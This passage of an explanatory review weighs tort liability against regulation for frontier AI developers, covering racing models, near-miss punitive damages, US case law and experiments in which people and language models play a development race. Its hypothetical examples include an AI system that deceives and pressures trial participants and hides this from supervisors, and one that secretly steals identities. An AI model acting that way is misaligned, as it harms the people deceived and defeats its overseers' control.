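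Smaller amounts of collateral would still discourage some deployments. Tan also argues that they would make the worst outcomes less likely, because the same flaws in a system could lead to either a survivable disaster or a fatal one, and the developer can't tell in advance which. This is a good argument if the two kinds of disaster share causes. But collateral doesn't reduce the prize, and Tan concedes that a developer might rationally forfeit the collateral to win. The paper's other remedy is to share the prize, and in its example the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent.

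The cancellation depends on strong assumptions, including that waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe and that each side thinks its rival's system is exactly as safe as its own. If a developer thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the $1 trillion catastrophe adds $100 billion to the value of going first. A worse catastrophe then makes the developer hurry more, and liability would have to reach $500 billion just to offset this effect. The rivals in Tan's model are also sovereign states, and no court could make the United States or China pay. The paper is a draft, and one of its proofs contains a sign error, though the result still holds after correction.

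### Firms that have their own reasons to slow down

In Tan's model, waiting achieves nothing because the rival's deployment is just as dangerous. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays behind the level safety research has reached. Once it passes that level, the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows with how far ahead it is. A leader can therefore reduce the risk for everyone by pausing.

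The firms race if racing poses little danger to them. If the danger is high, permanent racing is no longer stable and they keep pace with safety research. In between, either can happen, because each firm's best choice depends on how it expects the other to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever the leader does. The leader can slow down until the rival catches up, which avoids some risk but loses its lead. Slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing, so it races. With the same technology and the same danger, the leader would prefer to slow down if the rival would also slow down after catching up.

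This model includes neither liability nor a mandate, but it helps show what each could do. In the middle range, a safety standard could work mainly by assuring each firm that the other will slow down, and it might not need severe penalties. Where the danger to the firms is low, they race even if the danger to everyone else is high, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account. Liability would make them do so, provided they survived to pay.

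The firms also have to know what their rivals are doing. Developers use models internally before they release them, so a firm can speed up without its rivals noticing. If rivals find out only at release, six months later, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, the firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. A disclosure rule could do the same, while lawsuits usually uncover this information only after someone has been harmed.

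Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the reasons for racing. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all three. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two bear the rest. Gan removes the prize incentive and this shared danger separately to measure the effect of each.

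| What each lab takes into account | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize and a third of the danger it adds | 50% | 75% |
| The prize and all of the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| A third of the danger, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as an illustration. The differences between the rows are more informative than the probabilities. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra and write the simulations.

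Gan doesn't model tort law, but the second row resembles exact compensation, since a lab that had to pay its rivals for the danger it imposed on them would take all of that danger into account. In that row the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half but stays far above its level under a common rule. The paper's figures imply a multiplier of 11, meaning that a lab would choose the common-rule speed by itself only if it had to bear 11 times the loss its speed caused. Each month saved raises a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 per cent because the money comes sooner and by 2.5 per cent because its chance of the prize improves, and only the 0.25 per cent counts under a common rule. The multiplier leaves out harm to the public, which doesn't enter the labs' payoffs, and a lab wiped out by a catastrophe couldn't pay damages.

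The prize matters less when the danger is lower. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe under racing at 25 per cent, the prize accounts for about 44 per cent of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from 65 per cent in the main case. Both figures are averages over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. In the lower-danger case, making labs bear the danger they create would address more than half of the problem.

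In this model, a rule that binds only one of the three labs reduces the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as the same rule would if it bound all three. If one lab adopts the common-rule speed and the other two are free to respond, those two reduce the share of computing power they devote to capability only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

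### Standards that backfire

A safety standard can also fail among the firms it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that develops a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, and both can spend money on safety. If the regulator sets a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone, the final product can be less safe than with no standard.

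A safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe, as some invented safety scores show. Without regulation, the developer builds a system with a score of 4 and the specialist improves it to 6. The developer would like to spend less, but if it delivered a 2, the specialist would improve it only to 4, and the product would sell badly. Now suppose a regulator requires a score of at least 5 from the specialist. The developer can then deliver a 2, because the law requires the specialist to raise it to 5. The product ends up with a score of 5 instead of 6.

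Laufer and colleagues find that stronger standards on both companies can avoid this and even leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other to do its part. Their result is therefore an argument against weak rules that apply only to the companies using a model, and much less against regulating developers.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a similar supply chain and finds no backfiring. A provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service, and bargains with each over the fee. Minimum safety levels increase spending on safety whether they apply to the provider or to the firms. Strict ones also reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy thinks Laufer and colleagues found backfiring because of how they represent the cost of safety and because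 they leave out competition between the firms and the details of bargaining. Both results come from theoretical models without data, so how common backfiring would be is unclear.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, the opposite of a race to the bottom. The firms bear the cost of accidents themselves, through lost reputation or penalties, so safer AI lowers a firm's costs and wins it business from competitors. The provider, which bears none of these costs directly, may spend too little on safety because its fees capture only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is liable for accidents.

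The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice and offensive language. It leaves out the pressures that make racing dangerous, because it excludes catastrophes and includes no reward for releasing first. It does show that competition isn't always bad for safety. The effect depends on whether the firm that cuts corners pays for the accidents.

Mandatory spending on safety can also lose some of its effect when firms respond by going faster. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety rises from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, at the expense of serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety requirement and a common limit on capability research, it would be 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary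 agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow a race, because it has no terms on speed.

### What courts and regulators would have to know

Baumann and Heine's formula requires a monetary value for the harm. A court can estimate the loss from stolen money or a wrecked factory, but it would struggle to do so for a manipulated election. No payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed most of the people who might sue. If a kind of harm never reaches court, no damages are awarded for it, whatever the multiplier.

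Even when the harm is clear, a court would have to estimate how much a firm expected to gain from the race and how strongly speed affected the risk. Investors' valuations give some idea of the gain, but there are no good estimates of the effect of speed for AI, and the right multiplier depends heavily on it. In the three-firm example, the right multiplier would rise from 3 to 9 if going 1 per cent faster made an accident 0.5 per cent more likely instead of 2 per cent. A legislature could spare courts these estimates by fixing one multiplier for all AI developers, but it would be too high for some harms and too low for others.

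A regulator setting a common pace has to decide how much delay is worthwhile, though it doesn't have to know what the prize is worth to any one firm. In Gan's main case, the common rule stretches an 18-month period of rapid progress to 69 months. Limiting the delay to a year still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. The calculation leaves out what the public would lose by getting better AI years later. A regulator who counted this loss would choose a shorter delay, but Gan's model can't be used to work out how much shorter. The regulator would then have to check how each lab was using its computers, because a lab would still gain by secretly speeding up.

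All of these models also assume that developers work out what is best for them and do it, but players in laboratory races may not.

If a regulator overestimates the danger, every developer has to wait, including one with good evidence that its system is safe. If a court or legislature sets the damages multiplier too high, that developer can still release, because it expects few accidents to pay for. Underestimating the danger is worse under liability when the prize is large, because every firm releases early and a court can raise the damages only after the harm has happened.

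## The legal dispute over which instrument should lead

Most of the lawyers would keep some role for both liability and regulation, but they disagree about which should lead. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for liability by comparing AI with climate change. We know roughly how much damage a ton of carbon dioxide does, but we can't trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax works better than lawsuits. With AI, Weil expects that the risk a model adds will be hard to estimate in advance, but that after an accident people will often be able to trace the harm to a system and its developer.

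He wants the liability to be strict, partly so that courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Strict liability also gives developers an incentive to find new precautions, which he values because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He thinks no set of rules short of a global ban on such systems could guarantee safety.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that liability can work while people still disagree about the danger. A legislature has to settle on a view of the risk before deciding how strict a rule to write. Under strict liability, a developer that thinks its model is safe can release it, and pays if it was wrong.

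But developers can be wrong about their own models. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to release may be those that most underestimate the danger. To address this, Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. He admits that this is partly regulation. The proposal also depends on insurers being willing and able to price the risk.

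Weil doesn't expect courts to make these changes quickly enough. He wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first cases arise, so that developers know what to expect. This weakens the claim that liability adapts sooner than statutes do, because his version of liability needs a statute first. But that statute would need less updating than a list of mandatory tests.

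### Paying for catastrophes that did not happen

Insurance and compensation cannot cover a harm that costs more than anyone can pay. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of such a harm when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, and they sue for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so the court adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each plaintiff. The developer pays $2.01 billion in total, a damages multiplier of 201.

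The catastrophe would have bankrupted the developer and might have shut down the courts, so the smaller accident may be the only chance to make the developer pay.

A jury would have trouble estimating the 0.2 per cent chance. If one expert put it at 0.2 per cent and another at 0.02 per cent, the first would recommend an award of $2 billion and the second $200 million. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem but replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. They also have to make it earlier, before a failure has shown them how the system goes wrong.

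The $2 billion award is large enough only if every such deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion. Many developers could not pay that, so near-miss damages work best when warning accidents are common. The award also includes nothing to offset the first-mover incentive, which is a separate reason to set damages above the harm.

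A plaintiff who received $20 million for a $100,000 injury would have a windfall. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses paying part of such awards into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall without reducing what the developer pays.

### Problems with near-miss damages

The people in the clinical trial could easily show which system had harmed them, but many other victims could not, even under strict liability.

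Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could encourage developers to make their models harder to trace. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy, and victims may never learn which model a criminal used. A jury can hold this riskier form of release against the developer under negligence, but strict liability does nothing to offset the advantage of being hard to trace.

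He also points out that courts often relax the rules on causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury has enough to find that the negligence caused it. Plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness may bring less evidence of it, so judges may be less generous to them on causation.

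Near-miss damages could also lead developers to prevent the warning accidents without reducing the larger danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system has a 10 per cent chance of a small accident that would bring a $2 billion award, so its developer expects to pay $200 million. The system also has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe. For $20 million, the developer can patch the behaviour that leads to the small accident without correcting the underlying fault. For $150 million, it can retrain the system and halve the chance of both events. The developer chooses the patch because it cuts expected awards by $200 million, while retraining cuts them by only $100 million, even though retraining would also prevent $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm.

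In an online discussion of his proposal, Weil accepts that developers might eliminate small warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. So he would allow punitive damages for a small accident only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing it would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. In the example, the patch would not have reduced that risk, so the small accident would bring no punitive damages. The developer would then have much less reason to buy the patch, but it would also pay nothing for the catastrophic risk.

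This correction stops the law from rewarding the wrong precaution, but it can't make up for a lack of informative accidents. Weil says elsewhere that liability can deter a large incident only if smaller and more likely ones are associated with it. He sees no strong reason to expect that warnings will be rare or misleading. But he notes that the system in his own example could have concealed its faults until it had a chance to do more harm, in which case it would have given no warning.

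The US Constitution is probably the hardest obstacle. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had refused in bad faith to settle claims against one of its customers. The Utah courts allowed $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages, but the US Supreme Court overturned the punitive award as a violation of due process. The Court set no fixed limit, but said that few punitive awards much above nine times compensation would be constitutional. It added that when compensation is substantial, the Constitution may allow no more than an equal amount in punitive damages.

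In Weil's example, punitive damages would have to be 200 times the $10 million in compensation to cover a $2 billion risk. If they were limited to nine times compensation, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5 per cent of the risk. If they were limited to the amount of compensation, it would pay $10 million, or 0.5 per cent.

When setting punitive damages, courts may consider potential harm as well as actual harm, but only potential harm to the plaintiff. The Supreme Court explained this limit in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), which held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Almost all the harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiff, so most of it would not count.

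Weil recognises that courts resist high multiples, though he says some precedents support them. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness. State courts and legislatures could not remove the constitutional limit on these multiples, but Weil argues that either could drop the malice or recklessness requirement. A legislature could impose a fine instead, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and a fine for creating risk would be closer to regulation than to tort.

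Weil also describes a race that liability could not address. In his example, Meta publishes a model, and Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up with the leading companies. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. The victim might be able to sue OpenAI, but Weil thinks it implausible that Meta could be liable for putting pressure on a competitor. He suggests that governments may need to regulate open release directly, and that slowing a race may require antitrust exemptions and international agreements. He still wants liability to be the main instrument, but more to make developers pay for the harm they cause than to slow racing.

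### Tort law in a supporting role

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they could have only one instrument. They still value tort law, partly because an industry may find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency. But they worry that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from investigating their own models or writing down what they find, because victims could use the records to prove negligence.

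Suppose, with invented figures again, that a model has a hidden flaw with a 10 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm. Correcting it would cost $40 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. If the developer never looks for the flaw, victims have only a one-in-five chance of proving negligence, so it expects to pay $10 million. If it finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, victims will certainly win and the jury will double the damages, so it expects to pay $100 million. A developer that knows about the flaw will therefore spend the $40 million to correct it. The developer does better by not looking, however, because it then expects to pay only $10 million.

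Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate risks, treat an investigation as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. If victims could always prove causation, strict liability would solve the problem in the example. The developer would expect to pay $50 million whether or not it knew about the flaw, so it would look for the flaw and fix it.

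Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would be enough in practice, because it can discourage developers from testing. Test results can help victims prove that the model caused their injuries, and juries tend to award more against a company that knew about the danger. He finds this especially worrying for AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Makers of other dangerous products often have to answer to a regulator if they don't test. He wants AI developers to have a legal duty to investigate, with independent experts or officials checking that they do it properly.

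This is a stronger reason for regulation than the familiar point that developers may be unable to pay damages, because it applies to small risks as well as catastrophic ones. It also counters Weil's argument that a developer that expects to be liable will probably follow a rule that is clearly worth having, even if the law doesn't require it. The developer in the example avoids liability by staying ignorant, so it would not run a worthwhile test unless it were required to.

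Liability could also make a race worse after an accident. A developer facing a lawsuit that would bankrupt it has little more to lose from another accident. Ramakrishnan argues that it might race even faster to try to earn enough to survive the judgment.

### Negligence and benefits to other people

Writing in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature. In his 2026 article, he calls regulation urgent because dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He still thinks that liability should accompany regulation and that negligence should remain the main rule.

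His main reason is that AI models benefit many people who don't pay the developer for those benefits. A developer under strict liability pays for all the harm its model does but doesn't receive all the value the model creates, so it may withdraw something useful. Suppose a feature that answers medical questions earns its developer $30 million, gives other people $200 million in benefits, and causes $50 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $180 million from the feature, but a strictly liable developer would lose $20 million on it and withdraw it. Under negligence, a careful developer wouldn't have to pay for that harm, so it would keep the feature.

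Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits and still charge for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer could take a general subsidy for AI and still withdraw the feature. To prevent that, the government would have to pay for the feature specifically, and it could hardly work out the right payment for everything a general-purpose model can do.

That objection to strict liability is good for everyday uses but weaker for capabilities with few benefits and enormous risks. One compromise would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would struggle to draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is more dangerous than one that only finds flaws in complicated software, but people also need such tools to defend themselves. A legislature could define a short list of capabilities more easily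 than a court could, though it would have to revise the list as technology changed.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives when a developer can't pay for the harm. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show what it expects to lose if it is strictly liable.

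| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss of assets | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under a negligence rule, it would choose the advanced programme if a court would treat that as reasonable care. It would spend $50 million on the advanced programme and owe nothing after a catastrophe, which is cheaper than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic programme.

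Negligence also gives the developer an incentive to choose the comprehensive programme. Ramakrishnan calls this incentive significant, but on his figures it is too small. A developer that takes no precautions expects to lose only $100 million, so it will not spend $200 million to avoid liability. Yet moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme would cost $150 million and prevent $800 million of expected harm. Only a rule enforced before release would get the developer to make that move.

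Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence covers the decision to release a model. Weil gives the example of a driver whose large SUV hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been safer. He expects them to ask whether an AI developer used established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the model.

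Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find the release itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The same reasoning could apply to a dangerous AI model, which would make negligence more useful against racing. But a model that needed three more months of testing is very different from a drug nobody should take.

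Ramakrishnan does want courts to fill some gaps in negligence law. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, for example, the customer may have no claim, because the duty of care usually doesn't cover purely financial losses. He would extend the duty to some conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the model did something clearly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide.

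Weil helped design a stricter solution, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. The bill would make the developer liable for an AI system's conduct if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user asks an AI system to start a profitable business, and the system secretly steals people's identities. Under Ramakrishnan's approach, the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

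### Doubts about courts and state law

Frazier (2025), in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risks consistently and fairly, and questions whether courts and state attorneys general know enough about the technology to enforce liability laws. He supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws and, according to his faculty profile at the University of Texas School of Law, warned that a patchwork of premature state rules could stall innovation nationwide. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special penalties for using AI would discourage adoption and favour large organisations over start-ups.

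Weil thinks limited government expertise is a reason to prefer liability, which leaves developers to decide which precautions to take. He also argues that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state requirements, because states that simply make developers pay for harm don't each impose their own list of safety measures.

This is only partly convincing. States could still differ on who pays when a criminal misuses a model and how much a jury may award, so a developer would face different costs in different states, though not conflicting instructions. Weil's near-miss damages would also require much more expertise from courts than ordinary strict liability does. But Frazier's objections support a federal law more than a moratorium. Stopping the states from acting wouldn't give Congress or a federal agency any more expertise, and if Congress did nothing, there would be no AI-specific rules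 at all.

The policy writer Dean Ball worries more about innovation. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he observes that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media all had some protection from liability. His list is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the protection caused the innovation, and it leaves out inventions from industries without such protection. Software companies have mostly avoided tort claims by disclaiming liability in their contracts. Ball expects courts to weaken this protection for AI, so he thinks developers should look for a compromise.

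One of Ball's suggestions is to let AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and business customers. A florist might get generous protection from its developer, while a hospital, where mistakes do more damage, would get less. Developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the difficult cases involve strangers who have no contract with the developer. Ball would allow contract terms that compensate third parties, but strangers wouldn't take part in the negotiations, so a legislature would probably have to set a minimum.

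Ball doesn't offer these contracts as a solution to catastrophes. He believes liability alone gives companies a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. Despite his concerns about regulators, he therefore agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues that liability is not enough for the largest risks.

### How to combine liability and regulation

A law can connect liability to a safety standard in several ways. The table shows what happens when a developer's model harms someone and the victim sues for negligence.

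| Effect of the standard | Developer broke the standard | Developer met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum | The breach is strong or conclusive evidence of negligence | The developer can argue that it was careful, but may still lose |
| A partial defence | The same | The developer avoids some liability, such as punitive damages |
| A complete defence | The same | The developer owes nothing |

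US courts normally treat a safety standard as a minimum. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, breaking a statute counts against a defendant if the statute was meant to protect victims from the kind of harm that happened. If a developer skipped a mandatory test for hacking ability and its model then helped someone attack a hospital, the victims could point to the missing test without having to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have run it. They would still have to show that running the test would have made a difference, for example by leading the developer to add safeguards.

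The threat of damages makes a standard easier to enforce, so it is most useful when regulators have trouble detecting violations. Regulation also helps liability, because developers can learn from a clear standard what courts are likely to expect of them.

Suppose a developer has met the standard, but its model still has a 3 per cent chance of causing a $2 billion harm. Another precaution would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 1 per cent, preventing $40 million of expected harm. If meeting the standard is a complete defence, the developer would skip the precaution. If the standard is only a minimum, skipping the precaution exposes the developer to as much as $60 million in expected damages. Assuming the precaution would protect it from liability, the developer should take it if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that a jury would find the minimum inadequate.

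Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such a defence could stop safety practices from improving while little is known about AI safety. Supporters argue that it would keep the combined burden of regulation and lawsuits from holding back innovation. California's SB 813, as Frazier described the proposal in 2025, would have shielded developers that complied with third-party standards, even those not written into law.

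Ball suggests two compromises. In the first, a central regulator could set mandatory standards, and developers that met them would get either complete protection from liability or firm limits on it. In the second, an industry or standards body could publish best practices, and developers could either follow them and be protected or use their own methods without protection. The optional version leaves more room for new ideas but would do less to slow a race, because a developer in a hurry could ignore the standard and accept the risk of lawsuits, especially if it had too little money to pay for a serious accident. Under the mandatory version, it would have to meet the standard before release.

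Liability can also encourage developers to investigate their models. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could consider extra damages for companies that cause harm after failing to investigate and disclose the risk, or failing to hire independent evaluators. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had used no independent evaluators. This would give them a reason to care about losses larger than the company's assets, though their own money would cover very little of the harm.

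Another of his suggestions bears more directly on racing. After a catastrophe, a developer could face penalties or extra damages if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer already used and that might have prevented the harm. If one company introduced a month-long test, its rivals would have a reason to run it too, so the company would lose less of its lead by going first. But rivals might still skip the test if the lead was valuable enough, and the rule would achieve nothing if no company introduced one. Ramakrishnan considers such changes worth exploring but doubts they could replace a legal duty to investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

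## Laboratory experiments on liability and on races

The case for liability assumes that developers take more care when carelessness could cost them more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of this assumption on people competing in pairs. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished.

Each player took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe, and if the rival chose Unsafe, 2 points for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds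 on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who lost faced none.

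### How large the penalty has to be

The table shows one player's expected points if each player makes the same choice in all nine rounds. The maximum risk of a setback is *r*.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *r*) | 68 × (1 − *r*) |

If the rival is Safe, the player gains by switching to Unsafe when *r* is below 51.5 per cent. If the rival is Unsafe, switching to Safe gives up any share of the prize and leaves only 5.4 points, so it helps only when *r* is above 92.1 per cent. Between these thresholds, both players may settle on Safe or both on Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two Unsafe players expect only 6.8 points each, compared with 59 if both were Safe, but neither gains by switching alone.

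Even when the maximum risk is above 51.5 per cent, a player who always chooses Safe is easy to beat. The rival can choose Unsafe once, choose Safe afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this strategy carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and earns about 99 points on average.

A player who starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move can make up that half step in the next round. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that this was the only stable one when the risk was 90 per cent. At 10 and 60 per cent, the stable strategies were to choose Unsafe every time, or to start Unsafe and then copy the rival. So among these strategies, even a 90 per cent risk keeps both players Safe only if each will respond to an Unsafe move with another. To do that, they must see each other's choices, as the players could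 but AI developers often can't.

### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group. But after the first round, the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often, 56.4 per cent of the time in the 90 per cent group and 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group. A second registered prediction, that players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task would influence how often they chose Unsafe, also failed.

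This doesn't show that penalties have no effect, because both groups were in the range where players could settle on either Safe or Unsafe, and where a higher penalty might not change their choices. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group, in which players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that accounted for players' backgrounds. The groups also took part at different times. About 69 per cent of the players analysed in the 10 per cent group were from South Africa, against 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group, so part of the difference may come from who the players were.

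The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after their registered predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. But the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in a regression that gave each pair its own baseline.

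The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included players' first choices. If a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't show what caused the choices.

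They recommend reducing competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but everyone in the experiment had a rival and the same prize to win, so we can't tell how much competition contributed to the Unsafe choices.

### How far a setback resembles liability

The setback works somewhat like damages against a company with limited assets. A less careful winner expects to lose more, but can't lose more than it has. On this reading, the 51.5 per cent threshold is very demanding, because a developer that always cut corners would have to face a better-than-even chance of losing everything it had gained from the race.

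However, a setback takes away the prize, so a larger prize also means a larger penalty. If the prize doubled to 200 points, the threshold would fall only slightly, to 50.8 per cent. Damages depend on the harm, not the prize. If an always-Unsafe winner had to pay a fixed amount, keeping both players Safe would require an expected payment of 62.6 points with the original prize and 112.6 points with the doubled one. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main reasons liability fails in theoretical models of races, which is that the prize can be far larger than the damages.

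The game also had no victims, because players who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings. Players knew the exact odds of a setback, which took effect as soon as the race ended. A developer facing a lawsuit would have to guess whether victims could prove their case, might wait years for a judgment, and could pass some of the loss to an insurer. It could also be sued for a dangerous product that came second, whereas the loser in the game kept their earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe.

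### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The team included Fernández Domingos and Han. The table shows how often people (excluding the first round) and five of the models chose Unsafe.

| Players | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
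| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the penalty rose, even between 60 and 90 per cent, where people became no more careful. GPT-5 nano mostly chose Safe whatever the penalty. Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano came close to the human average, but its copies varied less than people did.

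A short description of the company's executive could affect the models' choices more than the penalty. In the models tested with six such descriptions, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rather than on the models in the table. Qwen correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a round would change the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. Larger models might do better. Each figure for a model also comes from only ten races. These results are therefore a poor guide to how AI companies would respond to liability.

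### Liability rules without a race

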